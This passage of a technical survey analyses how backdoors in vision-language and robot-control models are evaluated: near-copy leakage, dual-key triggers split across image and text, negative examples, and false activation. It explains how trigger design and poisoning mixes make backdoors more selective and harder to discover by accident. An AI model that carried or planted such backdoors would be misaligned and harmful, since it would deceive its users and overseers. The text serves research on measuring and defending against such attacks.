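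The patch has a high NLR for another reason. Its model answers "clown" to 64% of questions about photographs with no trigger. The exact patch raises that rate by only 16 percentage points, and the near copies raise it by 15 and 18. Most of the apparent leakage is a general failure, which also explains the drop in clean accuracy. The patch would seem more precise than the icon if judged by NLR alone, so evaluators should always report the false positive rate too.

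With 1% of the data poisoned, none of the three backdoors worked, and no NLR was above 0.016. At 3% and above, the icon and text triggers worked, and so did their near copies. If there is a poisoning rate at which only the exact trigger works, it lies between 1% and 3%, where the study has no measurements.

Two near copies per trigger is also a very small sample. Icons and patches have no equivalent of edit distance, and Chang and colleagues describe their variants as a stress test rather than a measured neighbourhood. The icon results show that the model doesn't distinguish between three particular icons, but not whether it would also respond to a road sign or a company logo.

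### Why near copies activate the backdoor

Strings allow a closer look, because the evaluator can move away from the trigger one edit at a time. Chang and colleagues first examined how the model represents such strings before its language part processes them. They took the representation $z_{\text{clean}}$ of a photograph and the representation $z_v$ of the same photograph with string $v$ drawn on it, and calculated the displacement

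$$\Delta z_v = z_v - z_{\text{clean}}$$

The exact trigger and its near copies shifted the representation in almost the same direction. If the language part of the model learns to answer "clown" after one of these shifts, it will tend to give the same answer after the others. On this account, leakage originates in how the model represents text before it learns any backdoor.

In tests on strings up to nine edits from the trigger, poisoning more of the data made the backdoor respond to a wider range of strings. With 3% or 10% of the data poisoned, the activation rate was high near the trigger and declined gradually with distance. With 30% poisoned, strings nine edits away still activated the backdoor more than half of the time, and with 50% they did so about 77% of the time.

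Nine edits can change almost every letter of a trigger, so spelling alone may not explain the last result. The model may have learned to respond to any string drawn in that style, much as the traffic-sign models responded to the box on any sign. This simpler rule was consistent with the training data. One could test for it by drawing unrelated words, such as "bakery", in the same typeface and position. The false positive rate doesn't test for it, because clean photographs contain no text in the trigger's style.

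### Near copies with correct labels

If missing examples cause the leakage, adding them should reduce it. Chang and colleagues trained more models on data that also included strings one edit away from the trigger, paired with the correct answers. These examples work like the cover images in the traffic-sign experiments, but they have a slightly wrong trigger instead of the wrong class.

When the exact trigger appeared in 10% of the training data and there were no near copies, strings nine edits away from the trigger activated the backdoor about 35% of the time. Adding one near copy for every ten exact triggers made the activation rate fall much faster as edit distance increased. With equal numbers of each, almost nothing but the exact trigger activated the backdoor. The near copies in training were all one edit from the trigger, but they also reduced activation by strings much further away.

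This result shows that similar displacements don't make leakage inevitable, although they explain why a model leaks by default. If the exact trigger and its near copies had identical representations, no choice of labels could have separated them. So either the representation keeps small differences that the displacement plot doesn't show, or fine-tuning changed the representation.

Yang and colleagues had already seen a similar drop in text classifiers. When they included incomplete triggers with correct labels in training, the average false triggered rate on five datasets fell from 55–99% to 4–10%, while attack success changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The correct labels may not explain the whole drop, because the new method also trained a different part of the model and used separate trigger words instead of a fixed sentence.

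### Editing programs and robot actions

Because a wrong action can do far more harm than a wrong answer about a photograph, Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two tasks in which the model's output controls something else. In image editing, the model writes a short program that edits a picture. The trigger "riddikulus" should make the model insert a joker emoji, and "monet" should make it blur the background. In the robot task, the model writes a sequence of actions, and the triggers "expelliarmus" and "Immobulus" should each add an unwanted action. All four triggers appear in the image, and the user's instruction stays the same.

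The table gives attack success rate (ASR) and NLR at one edit. The first figure in each pair comes from training without near copies, and the second from training with them.

| Task and trigger | Model | ASR | NLR at one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, "riddikulus" | InternVL | 0.92 → 1.00 | 0.76 → 0.04 |
| Editing, "riddikulus" | Qwen2.5-VL | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.76 → 0.00 |
| Editing, "monet" | InternVL | 0.60 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.36 |
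| Editing, "monet" | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.00 |
| Robot, "expelliarmus" | InternVL | 0.12 → 0.20 | 0.12 → 0.12 |
| Robot, "expelliarmus" | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.00 |
| Robot, "Immobulus" | InternVL | 0.88 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.40 |
| Robot, "Immobulus" | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.96 → 0.72 | 0.80 → 0.72 |

In image editing, training on near copies of the trigger sharply reduced leakage with little or no loss of attack success. The results for robot actions are mixed. The "expelliarmus" backdoor hardly worked in the first place, so its low NLR is not evidence of precision. For "Immobulus", attack success fell in both models when near copies were added. In Qwen2.5-VL, leakage barely changed for strings one edit away from the trigger, and at three edits it was 0.92 with or without the near copies. After training with near copies, a string three edits away activated that model's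 backdoor more often than the trigger did.

The test sets are too small to distinguish similar rates. The editing dataset has 250 samples and the robot dataset has 100. Chang and colleagues held out a fifth of each, which leaves 50 and 20 for testing. But nearly all the published rates are multiples of 0.04, which would fit 25 test cases. With 25 cases, the drop from 0.80 to 0.72 is a difference of two cases and could easily be chance. The drop from 0.76 to 0.04 is from 19 cases to one, which is unlikely to be chance. Even if no leakage is measured in 25 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

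### When edit distance is a poor guide

The experiments with strings in images suggest that leakage declines with edit distance. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) found a different pattern in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, a robot's joint positions and a written instruction into movements. One of their backdoors requires both a small offset in the reported joint positions and the tag [DISRUPT] at the end of the instruction. A second tag, [RESTORE], is meant to make the model behave normally.

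They kept the offset in place and changed the wording of the instruction, using 100 frames from a cube-sorting task:

| Change to the instruction | Share of frames with the attacker's action |
|---|---|
| None (exact tag at the end) | 67% |
| Tag in lower case | 69% |
| Extra spaces inside the brackets | 69% |
| Tag in the middle of the sentence | 52% |
| Tag at the start | 20% |
| KEY in brackets | 48% |
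| STOP in brackets | 32% |
| T3 in brackets | 10% |
| Paraphrases such as "attack now" | 0% |
| No tag | 0% |

Changing all seven letters to lower case made no real difference, since 67% and 69% are only two frames apart. But the plain word "disrupt", which is the lower-case tag without its two brackets and which Syeda and Elmahallawy count among the paraphrases, never activated the backdoor. KEY in brackets shares no letters with the original tag, yet it activated the backdoor in almost half of the frames. The model seems to have learned to respond to a short tag in brackets more than to a particular word or its meaning, which a test using only misspellings of DISRUPT would not show.

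A useful set of near copies should therefore cover similarity in spelling, format, position and meaning. Averaging the results into one NLR would hide the differences between them. The three unseen tags average 30% but range from 10% to 48%, so the average depends heavily on which tags the evaluator chose.

A near copy of the trigger can also disrupt a model badly without activating the backdoor. With the paraphrases, the robot's next action was close to its normal one in only 25% to 37% of frames, and with no tag it was close in 24%. In most of the remaining frames, the robot did something that was neither normal nor what the attacker wanted, probably because the offset in the joint positions disturbed it. NLR can still be zero in such cases because it counts only the attacker's output. These figures come from one backdoor on one task and cover only the first step of each movement.

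### Objects as triggers

*BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used a kitchen knife and a vase as triggers for simulated household robots. When the knife comes into view, for example, the robot is meant to abandon its task and put the knife on the sofa. Because a physical object never looks exactly the same twice, the backdoor has to recognise it from any angle, which makes it harder to keep the robot from reacting to other things.

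Zhan and colleagues measure the false triggering rate, the share of scenes without the trigger in which the robot's written reasoning still activates the backdoor, for instance by stating that it sees a knife. This rate measures false activation rather than NLR, because the scenes don't need to contain anything similar to a knife. After ordinary fine-tuning on normal and attack examples, the rate ranged from 7% to 81%, depending on the model and simulator.

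A second training stage, contrastive trigger learning, uses pairs of views that are identical except that one contains the trigger. It trains the model to prefer the attacker's action when the trigger is present and the normal action when it is absent. Adding this stage reduced the false triggering rate to zero and increased attack success in all four combinations of two open models and two simulators.

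A second score combines false alarms and misses. Precision is the share of activations that are correct, recall is the share of trigger appearances that cause an activation, and

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

For InternVL3 in the first simulator, $F_1$ rose from 0.562 to 0.951. For Qwen2-VL in the second, it rose only from 0.667 to 0.721, even though false triggering fell from 22.5% to zero. If none of the remaining activations were false, an $F_1$ of 0.721 would mean that the robot reacted to only about 56% of trigger appearances. Zhan and colleagues attribute most failed attacks in that simulator to the backdoor staying inactive, partly because the vase was small or hidden. These misses can't be distinguished from false alarms using $F_1$ alone.

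The two rates also use different criteria. An attack counts as successful only if the object ends up where the attacker wanted it, while a false activation is counted from the written reasoning alone. If a robot reasons about a knife and then fails to pick it up, that counts as a false activation in one test and a failed attack in the other.

Each training pair shows the same scene with and without a vase. No pair replaces the vase with a jug or a bottle, so a false triggering rate of zero doesn't show whether similar objects activate the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues show that partly visible vases and scenes with several different-looking vases activate the backdoor. Activation by a different vase is leakage if the attacker meant one particular vase as the trigger, but it is intended behavior if the attacker meant any vase.

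### Full stops and ellipses

The data sometimes already contains near copies of the trigger. In *Meme Trojan*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of hateful memes by placing two dots after the text in the picture. The dots were meant to make the detector classify a hateful meme as harmless. They are inconspicuous, but they look like a full stop or an ellipsis, which many ordinary memes contain.

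To reduce false activation, Wang and colleagues altered the fine detail of the dots so that the model could distinguish them from normal dots but people could not. They judged the effect by clean accuracy, which rose by 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points across six detectors on FBHM, a collection of memes from Facebook, when people typed in the text of each meme. On another dataset, HarMeme, one detector's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 78.0%.

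Clean accuracy measures this problem only indirectly. It includes memes without such punctuation, which can't reveal the problem and dilute the result. A false activation also produces the answer "not hateful", which clean accuracy counts as correct for about 62% of the memes in FBHM. A direct measure would compare how often detectors with and without the backdoor classify hateful memes containing ordinary full stops or ellipses as harmless.

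The altered dots can also solve only part of the problem, because these detectors read the picture and its text separately. Software extracts the same two characters from the altered trigger as from the original, so any confusion with punctuation on the text side should remain.

### Triggers that users are meant to set off

Attackers sometimes want near copies of the trigger to work, although the term "leakage" implies that they don't. An attacker who puts a printed string in a street can't control how it will look on camera, so a backdoor that tolerates one misread letter may be more useful. The text trigger of Chang and colleagues, for example, still worked in 92% of cases after rotation. They ran that test on models trained without near copies, so it is unclear whether a more precise backdoor would withstand rotation as well.

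Some attackers want ordinary users to activate the backdoor, though this would expose most other backdoors. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that use common words as triggers. In one example, a merchant tampers with a product search so that every query containing "T-shirt" returns a particular product. Customers supply the trigger themselves, so the attacker needs no access to the system after release.

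Zhang and colleagues tested image search using queries that combined a picture with a written change to it. With "flower" as the trigger, the strongest version of the attack ranked a Hello Kitty picture first for 98.6% of queries containing the word. On a set of questions about medical images, the trigger "gray" produced the answer "not-seen" 99.6% of the time. The researchers consider such high rates a possible disadvantage, since customers who always see the same product may become suspicious, so they developed a way to adjust the rate. In one test, it reduced the share of triggered queries with the attacker's picture in the first ten results from 100% to 5%. A low success rate could therefore be the attacker's choice rather than a sign that the backdoor failed.

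The figures for normal performance need the same care because the clean test set excludes every query that contains the trigger word. On FashionIQ, a set of clothing searches, the share of the remaining queries with the right item among the first 50 results was 61.6% without a backdoor and 60.6% with the strongest one. But about 8% of the original queries contained the trigger "red", so these figures leave out the customers whom the attack affects. If the trigger were a rare string, removing the queries that contain it would not change the figures.

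Even when the trigger is a common word, an evaluator can ask whether the backdoor affects queries the attacker didn't intend it to. A search for a "crimson" or "reddish" dress has a similar meaning to one for a red dress but doesn't contain the word "red". A search for a dress that is "not red" contains the word, although the customer wants the opposite. Zhang and colleagues divide queries only by whether the word is present and report only normal search quality for those without it, so they don't show whether related words also bring up the attacker's picture. To measure NLR for such a trigger, an evaluator would first have to state which queries the attacker wants to affect.

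Other attackers use ordinary words as triggers but still want few accidental activations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies text-only agents whose backdoors respond to combinations of words. It reports false activation on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries for one-word triggers, and on 0.2% to 0.3% for two-word triggers. Attack success was above 94% throughout and improved with longer combinations. At a million such queries a day, moving from one word to two would reduce accidental activations from about 10,000 to about 3,000.

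## Triggers with one part in the image and one in the text

Requiring two words instead of one made accidental activation rarer in text-only agents. With a model that takes both images and text, an attacker can put one part of the trigger in the image and the other in the text, and train the model to act only when both are present. Ordinary inputs should seldom contain both parts, and someone who inspects only the images or only the text will see at most one part of the trigger.

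Testing such a backdoor requires four groups of inputs: those with neither part of the trigger, only the image part, only the text part, and both parts. Attack success rate covers only the last group. Partial-trigger success, the share of inputs with only one part that activate the backdoor, shows whether the backdoor needs both parts.

Suppose a backdoor activates on 99% of inputs with both the word and the patch, on 98% of the same inputs with only the word, and on none with only the patch. Adding the patch to the word raises the success rate by only one percentage point, so this is in effect a text backdoor. Anyone who types the word will almost certainly set it off, whatever the picture shows. Another backdoor that activates on 90% of inputs with both parts and 2% with only the word looks weaker by the usual measure, joint success, but it comes much closer to what the attacker wanted.

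### Dual-key backdoors

*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design. Its models receive a photograph and a question about it. The text part of the trigger is the word "consider" at the start of the question, and the image part is a small square patch in the middle of the photograph. The backdoored model should answer "wallet" when both parts are present. "Wallet" is almost never the right answer in the dataset, so a model without the backdoor would have a partial-trigger success near zero.

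The altered examples made up 1% of the training data and were split into three equal groups. One group contained both parts of the trigger, the word and the patch, with the answer "wallet". Another contained only the word and the third only the patch, and both kept the correct answer. These single-part negative examples serve the same purpose as cover images and correctly labelled near copies of a trigger.

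Walmer and colleagues compared single-colour patches, patches cropped from photographs of objects, and patches optimised to make the model's object detector report a particular object. They tested five patches of each type and trained eight models per patch.

| Visual trigger | Both parts | Image part only | Question part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid colour (average) | 74.4% | 0.03% | 29.1% |
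| Cropped object (average) | 68.7% | 0.01% | 38.8% |
| Optimised (average) | 91.6% | 0.10% | 7.4% |
| Best optimised patch | 98.3% | 0.22% | 1.1% |

The patch alone hardly ever activated the backdoor, but the word alone often did, except with the best patches. In the worst case, which used a patch cropped from a picture of a plaid shirt, the attack succeeded 63% of the time with both the patch and the word, and 51% of the time with the word alone.

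They also trained models without the two single-part groups. With the best patch, joint success rose from 98.3% to 99.99%, but question-only success rose from 1.1% to 98.15%. With a magenta patch, joint success rose from 78.5% to 100%, and question-only success rose from 22.7% to 100%. Comparing models by attack success rate alone would therefore favor the ones trained without these groups, even though the question part almost always triggers their backdoor without the patch.

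### Why the model relies on the word

The word reaches the model as the same token every time, but the patch first has to pass through an object detector. The detector, which other researchers trained without the patch, stays fixed and passes on only 36 regions per photograph. It often produced no region for solid patches, or labeled them inconsistently, for example as a blue sign or a lit screen. If the detector's output contains no trace of the patch, the rest of the model receives the same input whether the trigger has both parts or only the word, so training can't teach it to distinguish the two cases.

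Walmer and colleagues showed the difference in clarity with single-part backdoors, which succeeded 100% of the time with the word alone, 97.3% with the best optimised patch and 61.2% with the magenta patch. Widening the magenta patch from 5% to 20% of the photograph's shorter side also improved the two-part backdoor, raising joint success from 65% to 89% and reducing question-only success from 41% to 10%.

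Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the best patch was easy to detect and the model still ignored it when there were no negative examples. Without such examples, the word alone was enough to fit the training labels, as with the box on the traffic signs.

One part of a trigger can also dominate the other in a text-only backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that requires both the string "cf" and an input above a certain length. Its training data included all four combinations of the two conditions, but the string could still dominate the weaker length signal unless the examples were chosen carefully. The part with the clearer signal seems to dominate, and in current multimodal models that is usually the text.

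### How many negative examples are enough?

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured how the success of partial triggers depends on the training data. Their measure, the false triggered rate, is the share of inputs with an incomplete trigger that produce the attacker's output, excluding inputs for which that output would be correct anyway. Yang and colleagues had used the same name for activation by fragments of a sentence.

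In the multimodal tests, the image part was a small red square and the text part was the word "perhaps". The square alone had a false triggered rate near zero, but the word alone sometimes had a rate above 60%. More poisoned data usually helped. For one model answering questions about photographs, raising the share of fully triggered examples from 1% to 5% increased joint success from 89.0% to 95.7% and reduced the word's false triggered rate from 21.9% to 6.0%. The number of negative examples rose proportionally, so this comparison doesn't show which increase caused the improvement.

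A test on a text-only model varied the number of negative examples separately. The model classified the emotion in a message, and the trigger was one word in the instruction plus another in the message. The instruction word alone activated the backdoor 35.1% of the time when there were half as many examples of each negative type as fully triggered examples, and 3.4% of the time when the numbers were equal. Huang and colleagues found a similar but stronger effect in a multimodal model.

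Training can also make the complete trigger less reliable. In a larger text-only model with 5% of the data fully triggered, no incomplete trigger activated the backdoor more than 0.9% of the time, but the complete trigger worked only 50.3% of the time, compared with 96.5% at 3% and 100% at 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that models sometimes learn from the negative examples that the trigger words should never have an effect. A low success rate for partial triggers, like a low NLR, is therefore little evidence of selectivity if the complete trigger seldom works.

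A trigger with $n$ parts has $2^n-2$ non-empty incomplete versions to test, which is two for a trigger with two parts, six for three and fourteen for four. Even this count assumes that each part stays in its own input. In the text-only experiments, the backdoor also activated when both words were in the instruction or both were in the message, although they had never appeared together there in training. Huang and colleagues had to add negative examples for these cases too.

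Images and text aren't fully separate channels for a backdoor. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes 13 vision-language models that learned a backdoor from text alone, with their vision encoders unchanged. Specially altered images could then activate the backdoor when paired with ordinary text, sometimes more effectively than the original text trigger. So a low image-only success rate, measured with the intended patch, doesn't rule out activation by other images.

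### The same triggers with and without negative examples

*BackdoorVLM* makes the broadest comparison, covering four types of two-part trigger, two open models and five kinds of attacker-chosen output. Examples with both parts of the trigger made up about 1% of the training data. A second set of runs also included two other versions of each of these examples, one with only the text part of the trigger and one with only the image part, both paired with the normal response.

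The table gives the results for one kind of output, in which the model should describe the *Mona Lisa* whatever the picture shows. The first figure in each pair is text-only success and the second is joint success.

| Model | Trigger pair | Without negative examples | With negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | BadNets-MM | 98.7% / 98.7% | 45.9% / 49.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Dual-Key | 97.0% / 98.4% | 43.4% / 55.5% |
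| LLaVA-1.5 | VL-Trojan | 96.8% / 98.6% | 26.8% / 77.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MABA* | 97.6% / 99.1% | 19.2% / 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | BadNets-MM | 97.9% / 98.5% | 8.8% / 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Dual-Key | 94.9% / 98.3% | 3.1% / 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VL-Trojan | 95.0% / 98.1% | 0.2% / 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MABA* | 86.8% / 96.2% | 4.0% / 94.6% |

Nearly all of these backdoors respond to the text part alone when trained without negative examples. With negative examples, Qwen2.5-VL learned to require both parts, though the backdoor then succeeded less often when both were present. LLaVA-1.5 did much worse on the same data. In the runs with negative examples, the image part alone never triggered the backdoor more than 1.8% of the time.

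The BadNets-MM results on LLaVA-1.5 illustrate what happens when a model can't use the image part of a trigger. This trigger combines the word "BadMagic" with a small patch of noise at a random position. When the attacker's output was a refusal, the model produced it 79.1% of the time with the word alone and 81.7% with both parts. When the output was compliance with a harmful request, the rates were 19.7% and 24.0%. For each of the five outputs, the patch added only 3 to 4 percentage points. When the same patch was the only trigger, LLaVA-1.5 produced the attacker's output, a description of the *Mona Lisa*, 0.6% of the time. If the model can't detect the patch, the word is paired with the attacker's output in half of the relevant training examples and with the normal response in the other half. The model can't fit both, so the attack's success rate could end up almost anywhere.

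The result for Qwen2.5-VL is more surprising, because the noise patch hardly worked there as a single trigger either (3.0% success) but raised activation from 8.8% to 84.7% in the two-part backdoor. The negative examples may explain this, since the model could fit them only by learning to detect the patch.

Results also varied with the attacker's target output. On LLaVA-1.5, VL-Trojan was close to ideal when the output was an extra sentence, with 0.2% text-only success and 96.8% joint success, compared with 26.8% and 77.8% when it was the *Mona Lisa*. On Qwen2.5-VL, the extra sentence did worse than the *Mona Lisa*, with 22.1% text-only success and 66.8% joint success. Partial-trigger success measured on one model with one output is therefore a poor predictor of how the same trigger will behave in another model or with another output.

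*BackdoorVLM* concludes that text still overwhelms the image after this training, because text-only success remains higher than image-only success. That is true of most of the results, but judging selectivity requires comparing each part alone with the two together. For VL-Trojan with the refusal target on Qwen2.5-VL, the word alone works 5.8% of the time, the patch alone never works, and both together work 98.4% of the time, so the backdoor depends heavily on both parts.

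### Measuring what each part contributes

In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) developed two measures of how much each part of a trigger contributes when both are present, which success rates for single parts don't directly show. They applied the measures to InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. Each trigger paired something in the picture with something in the text, such as eyeglasses with the word "anonymous".

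The measures start from a score $v$ for the edited picture. It is the picture's CLIP similarity to the attacker's target image, minus its similarity to the correct output. Write $v(\varnothing)$, $v(I)$, $v(T)$ and $v(I,T)$ for the scores with no trigger, only the image part, only the text part, and both. The contribution of the image part is

$$\phi_I=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(I,T)-v(T)\bigr]$$

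This is the average of what the image part adds on its own and what it adds when the text part is already there. Swapping $I$ and $T$ gives the text part's contribution, $\phi_T$. Both are Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among the players. The interaction between the parts is

$$\mathcal{I}=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

To see why both measures are needed, suppose that full activation raises the score by 1:

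| What activates the backdoor | Image contribution | Text contribution | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only both parts together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either part | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The text part, whatever the image | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The contributions alone can't distinguish a backdoor that needs both parts from one that needs either. The interaction can.

Wang and colleagues found results close to the last row, which they call "backdoor modality collapse". When 5% of the training data had both parts of the trigger, a white box paired with the word "mignneko" had an image contribution of 0.005, a text contribution of 0.953 and an interaction of −0.009. For eyeglasses paired with "anonymous", the values were 0.106, 0.891 and −0.219.

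The eyeglasses push the picture slightly towards the target only when the word is missing, so it is misleading to say that they contribute about a tenth of the effect. By the two formulas, the image part adds $\phi_I-\mathcal{I}/2$ on its own and $\phi_I+\mathcal{I}/2$ when the text part is present. For the eyeglasses, these values are about 0.216 and −0.003.

A weak image trigger doesn't fully explain the collapse. When the researchers trained models with only the image part, it succeeded on 61% to 78% of triggered inputs, compared with 99.6% for the text part. They also trained models on a mix of examples containing only the word, only the image part, or both, all with the attacker's output, so either part should have worked alone. But with 5% of the data in each group, the white box contributed only 0.006, although it had succeeded 77.6% of the time when trained by itself.

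None of these models was trained on one part of the trigger alone paired with the *correct* output. The runs that used only complete triggers therefore resemble those in which Walmer and colleagues removed the negative examples, and they had the same outcome. It is still unknown whether negative examples would prevent the collapse in diffusion models.

### A robot backdoor that needs both parts

Syeda and Elmahallawy did train with negative examples, and on one task their backdoor rarely responded to the image part of the trigger alone. Besides the backdoor that responds to a tag in the instruction, they built one that requires both an offset in the robot's reported joint positions and a checkerboard noise pattern in its camera images. On the cube-sorting task, the attack succeeded 75% to 81% of the time with both parts present, across five strengths of the pattern, and at most 4% of the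 time with the pattern alone.

Neither part of this trigger is text, so the result doesn't show that a model can avoid relying on a word. The vision-only test was also easier to pass than it sounds, because it showed only one of the pattern's two overlaid halves. When the researchers replaced the two halves with a single pattern and tested that in full, vision-only success was 12% and joint success was 81%, which is still a clear separation but a less impressive one.

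The same design failed on a second task, picking up a brick and placing it in a box. The backdoor activated in 43% of frames under the intended condition and in 46% under an unintended one.

A three-part version, which adds the tag [DISRUPT] to the instruction, worked on both tasks, with joint success rates of 71% and 63%. None of the six incomplete combinations produced the attacker's action. This is better evidence that a model can learn to require text and something else, though the incomplete triggers again used only half of the image pattern. With 100 test frames per condition, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

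### Is accidental discovery less likely?

Walmer and colleagues argue that dividing a trigger between image and text makes the likelihood of accidental discovery "exponentially smaller". Huang and colleagues likewise expect fewer false activations by ordinary users. If each of $n$ parts appears by chance in a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of the others, all of them appear together in a fraction $p^n$. With $p=0.001$, one part appears in 1,000 of a million inputs, and two parts appear together in one.

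This calculation assumes that a single part never activates the backdoor. If the text part appears in a fraction $p_T$ of inputs and the image part in a fraction $p_I$, and if $r_T$, $r_I$ and $r_B$ are the activation rates with the text part only, the image part only and both, the share of inputs that activate the backdoor by accident is

$$p_T(1-p_I)\,r_T+p_I(1-p_T)\,r_I+p_Tp_I\,r_B$$

leaving aside activation with neither part. Here are the results for a million questions, with both fractions set to 0.001 for illustration and the activation rates taken from the experiments on visual question answering:

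| Backdoor | Expected accidental activations |
|---|---|
| Word only, by design | 1,000 |
| Best patch, without negative examples | 982 |
| Average solid patch, with negative examples | 291 |
| Best patch, with negative examples | 14 |
| Ideal backdoor that needs both parts | 1 |

Even the best of these backdoors would activate by accident about fourteen times as often as the simple argument predicts. Most of those activations come from questions with the word but no patch, although the word alone activates the backdoor only 1.1% of the time. Making the patch rarer would hardly help, because the total can't fall much below $p_T r_T$, or about 11 in this example. The average solid patch reduces accidental activations by a factor of only three or four compared with a plain text backdoor.

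The other assumption is that the two parts occur independently. This is reasonable for the word "consider" and an artificial patch, but less so when the word names something in the image, because people usually ask about what they can see. Suppose the image part is a vase and the text part is the word "vase", and each occurs in one input in a thousand. In a million inputs, 1,000 would contain the word. If 900 of those also show a vase, both parts occur together 900 times, rather than the one time expected under independence. The backdoor could have a partial-trigger success of zero and still activate almost as often as one that needs only the word.

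Natural look-alikes matter here too. The best patch worked because the detector identified it as purple flowers, and Walmer and colleagues deliberately chose objects that the detector already reported occasionally in ordinary photographs. A question beginning with "consider" about a picture of real purple flowers might therefore activate the backdoor. To estimate the risk of accidental discovery, an evaluator would have to count how often such pairs occur in ordinary use and test the backdoor on them.

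## Accuracy and false activation on untriggered inputs

The accidental activations discussed so far involve inputs with a near copy of the trigger or one of its parts. Most inputs contain neither. A backdoor can still affect them, either by making the model worse at its ordinary work or by making it produce the attacker's output anyway. Clean accuracy measures the ordinary work. For a classifier $f$ and $N$ untriggered test inputs $x$ with true classes $y$, it is

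$$\mathrm{CA}=\frac{\#\{(x,y):\ f(x)=y\}}{N}$$

### Scores for captions, answers and searches

A caption has no single correct wording, so researchers compare it with several captions that people wrote for the same image. CIDEr, a common score for this, counts the phrases of one to four words in each caption and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the whole collection. For each phrase length $n$, this turns a caption $c$ into a list of numbers $g_n(c)$. With $m$ human captions $s_1,\dots,s_m$,

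$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\bigl(g_n(c),\,g_n(s_j)\bigr)$$

Papers multiply CIDEr scores by a constant, so the scores aren't percentages and often exceed 100. Captions score higher when their wording is closer to that of the human captions, so an accurate paragraph will score badly if the human captions are single short sentences.

The usual score for visual question answering (VQA) compares the model's answer with ten people's answers. If $k$ of them match the model's, it gets roughly $\min(k/3,\,1)$ points, so three matches earn full credit.

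For retrieval models, recall at $K$ measures the share of queries whose correct match is among the first $K$ results. It depends heavily on what the model has to search. For example, Xiang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 0.98 for one of the CLIP attacks they rebuilt and an image-to-text recall at 1 of 0.31 for another. Picking one of ten class names is much easier than finding one caption in a large pool, so the lower score doesn't mean that the second attack did more damage. Each score is informative only when compared with the same metric for a clean reference, the model without a backdoor.

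### False activation

False activation is the attacker's output appearing on an input with no trigger. For a classifier with target class $y^\star$, its rate is

$$\mathrm{FA}=\frac{\#\{(x,y):\ y\neq y^\star\ \text{and}\ f(x)=y^\star\}}{\#\{(x,y):\ y\neq y^\star\}}$$

The false activation rate is the attack success rate computed on inputs without the trigger. Clean accuracy can't replace it, because it counts all mistakes equally. For example, two models could each classify 90% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly, with airplane as the target class. If one spreads its 1,000 mistakes evenly over all classes, it labels about 100 of the 9,000 non-airplane images as airplane, a false activation rate of 1.1%. If all of the other model's mistakes are non-airplane images labelled as airplane, its rate is 11.1%.

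Like leakage, false activation needs a clean reference, since a model without a backdoor also calls some ships airplanes.

### Which model is the clean one?

In *BackdoorVLM*, poisoning seems to make LLaVA-1.5 much better at describing pictures. Its CIDEr score rises from 106.1 in the row labelled "Clean" to about 126 in the backdoored versions. Its VQA score falls from 76.7 to about 75.2, which *BackdoorVLM* treats as a minor drop.

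Neither change is strong evidence about the backdoor's effect, because the "Clean" row is the original model before any fine-tuning. Unlike that model, the backdoored versions had also been fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary examples, including captions from COCO, the source of the caption test. *BackdoorVLM* warns that CIDEr can change substantially with fine-tuning because of format and style differences. The effect is even larger in Qwen2.5-VL, whose score rises from 37.6 to about 138.

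The benchmark has no results for a model fine-tuned the same way without a backdoor, but models on which the attack failed can partly serve as that control. In attacks meant to add an extra sentence to the answer, a small noise patch never worked as a trigger, while a single word worked every time. Both kinds of model were trained on the same ordinary examples, plus about 1% poisoned data.

| Model | Version | Attack success | CIDEr | VQA score |
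|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Original | – | 106.1 | 76.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Patch trigger, failed | 0.0% | 126.2 | 75.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Word trigger, worked | 100.0% | 126.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Original | – | 37.6 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Patch trigger, failed | 0.0% | 138.2 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Word trigger, worked | 100.0% | 137.8 | 81.7 |

Compared with this reference, the working backdoor lowers the VQA score by 0.1 points in both models. Almost all of the 1.5-point drop in LLaVA also occurs when the backdoor fails, so fine-tuning is probably the cause.

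The failed models are still an imperfect reference, because they also trained on examples with the attacker's output. A fair reference model would start from the same original model and train with the same settings on the same ordinary examples, plus the examples the attacker altered, with the trigger removed and the correct answers restored. Training each model several times would show how much the scores vary by chance. That variation may be considerable. *BackdoorVLM* reports results for the patch trigger at 5% poisoning in two places, apparently with the same training set-up. For the refusal backdoor, the scores are 125.2 and 75.2 in one place and 121.5 and 74.2 in the other.

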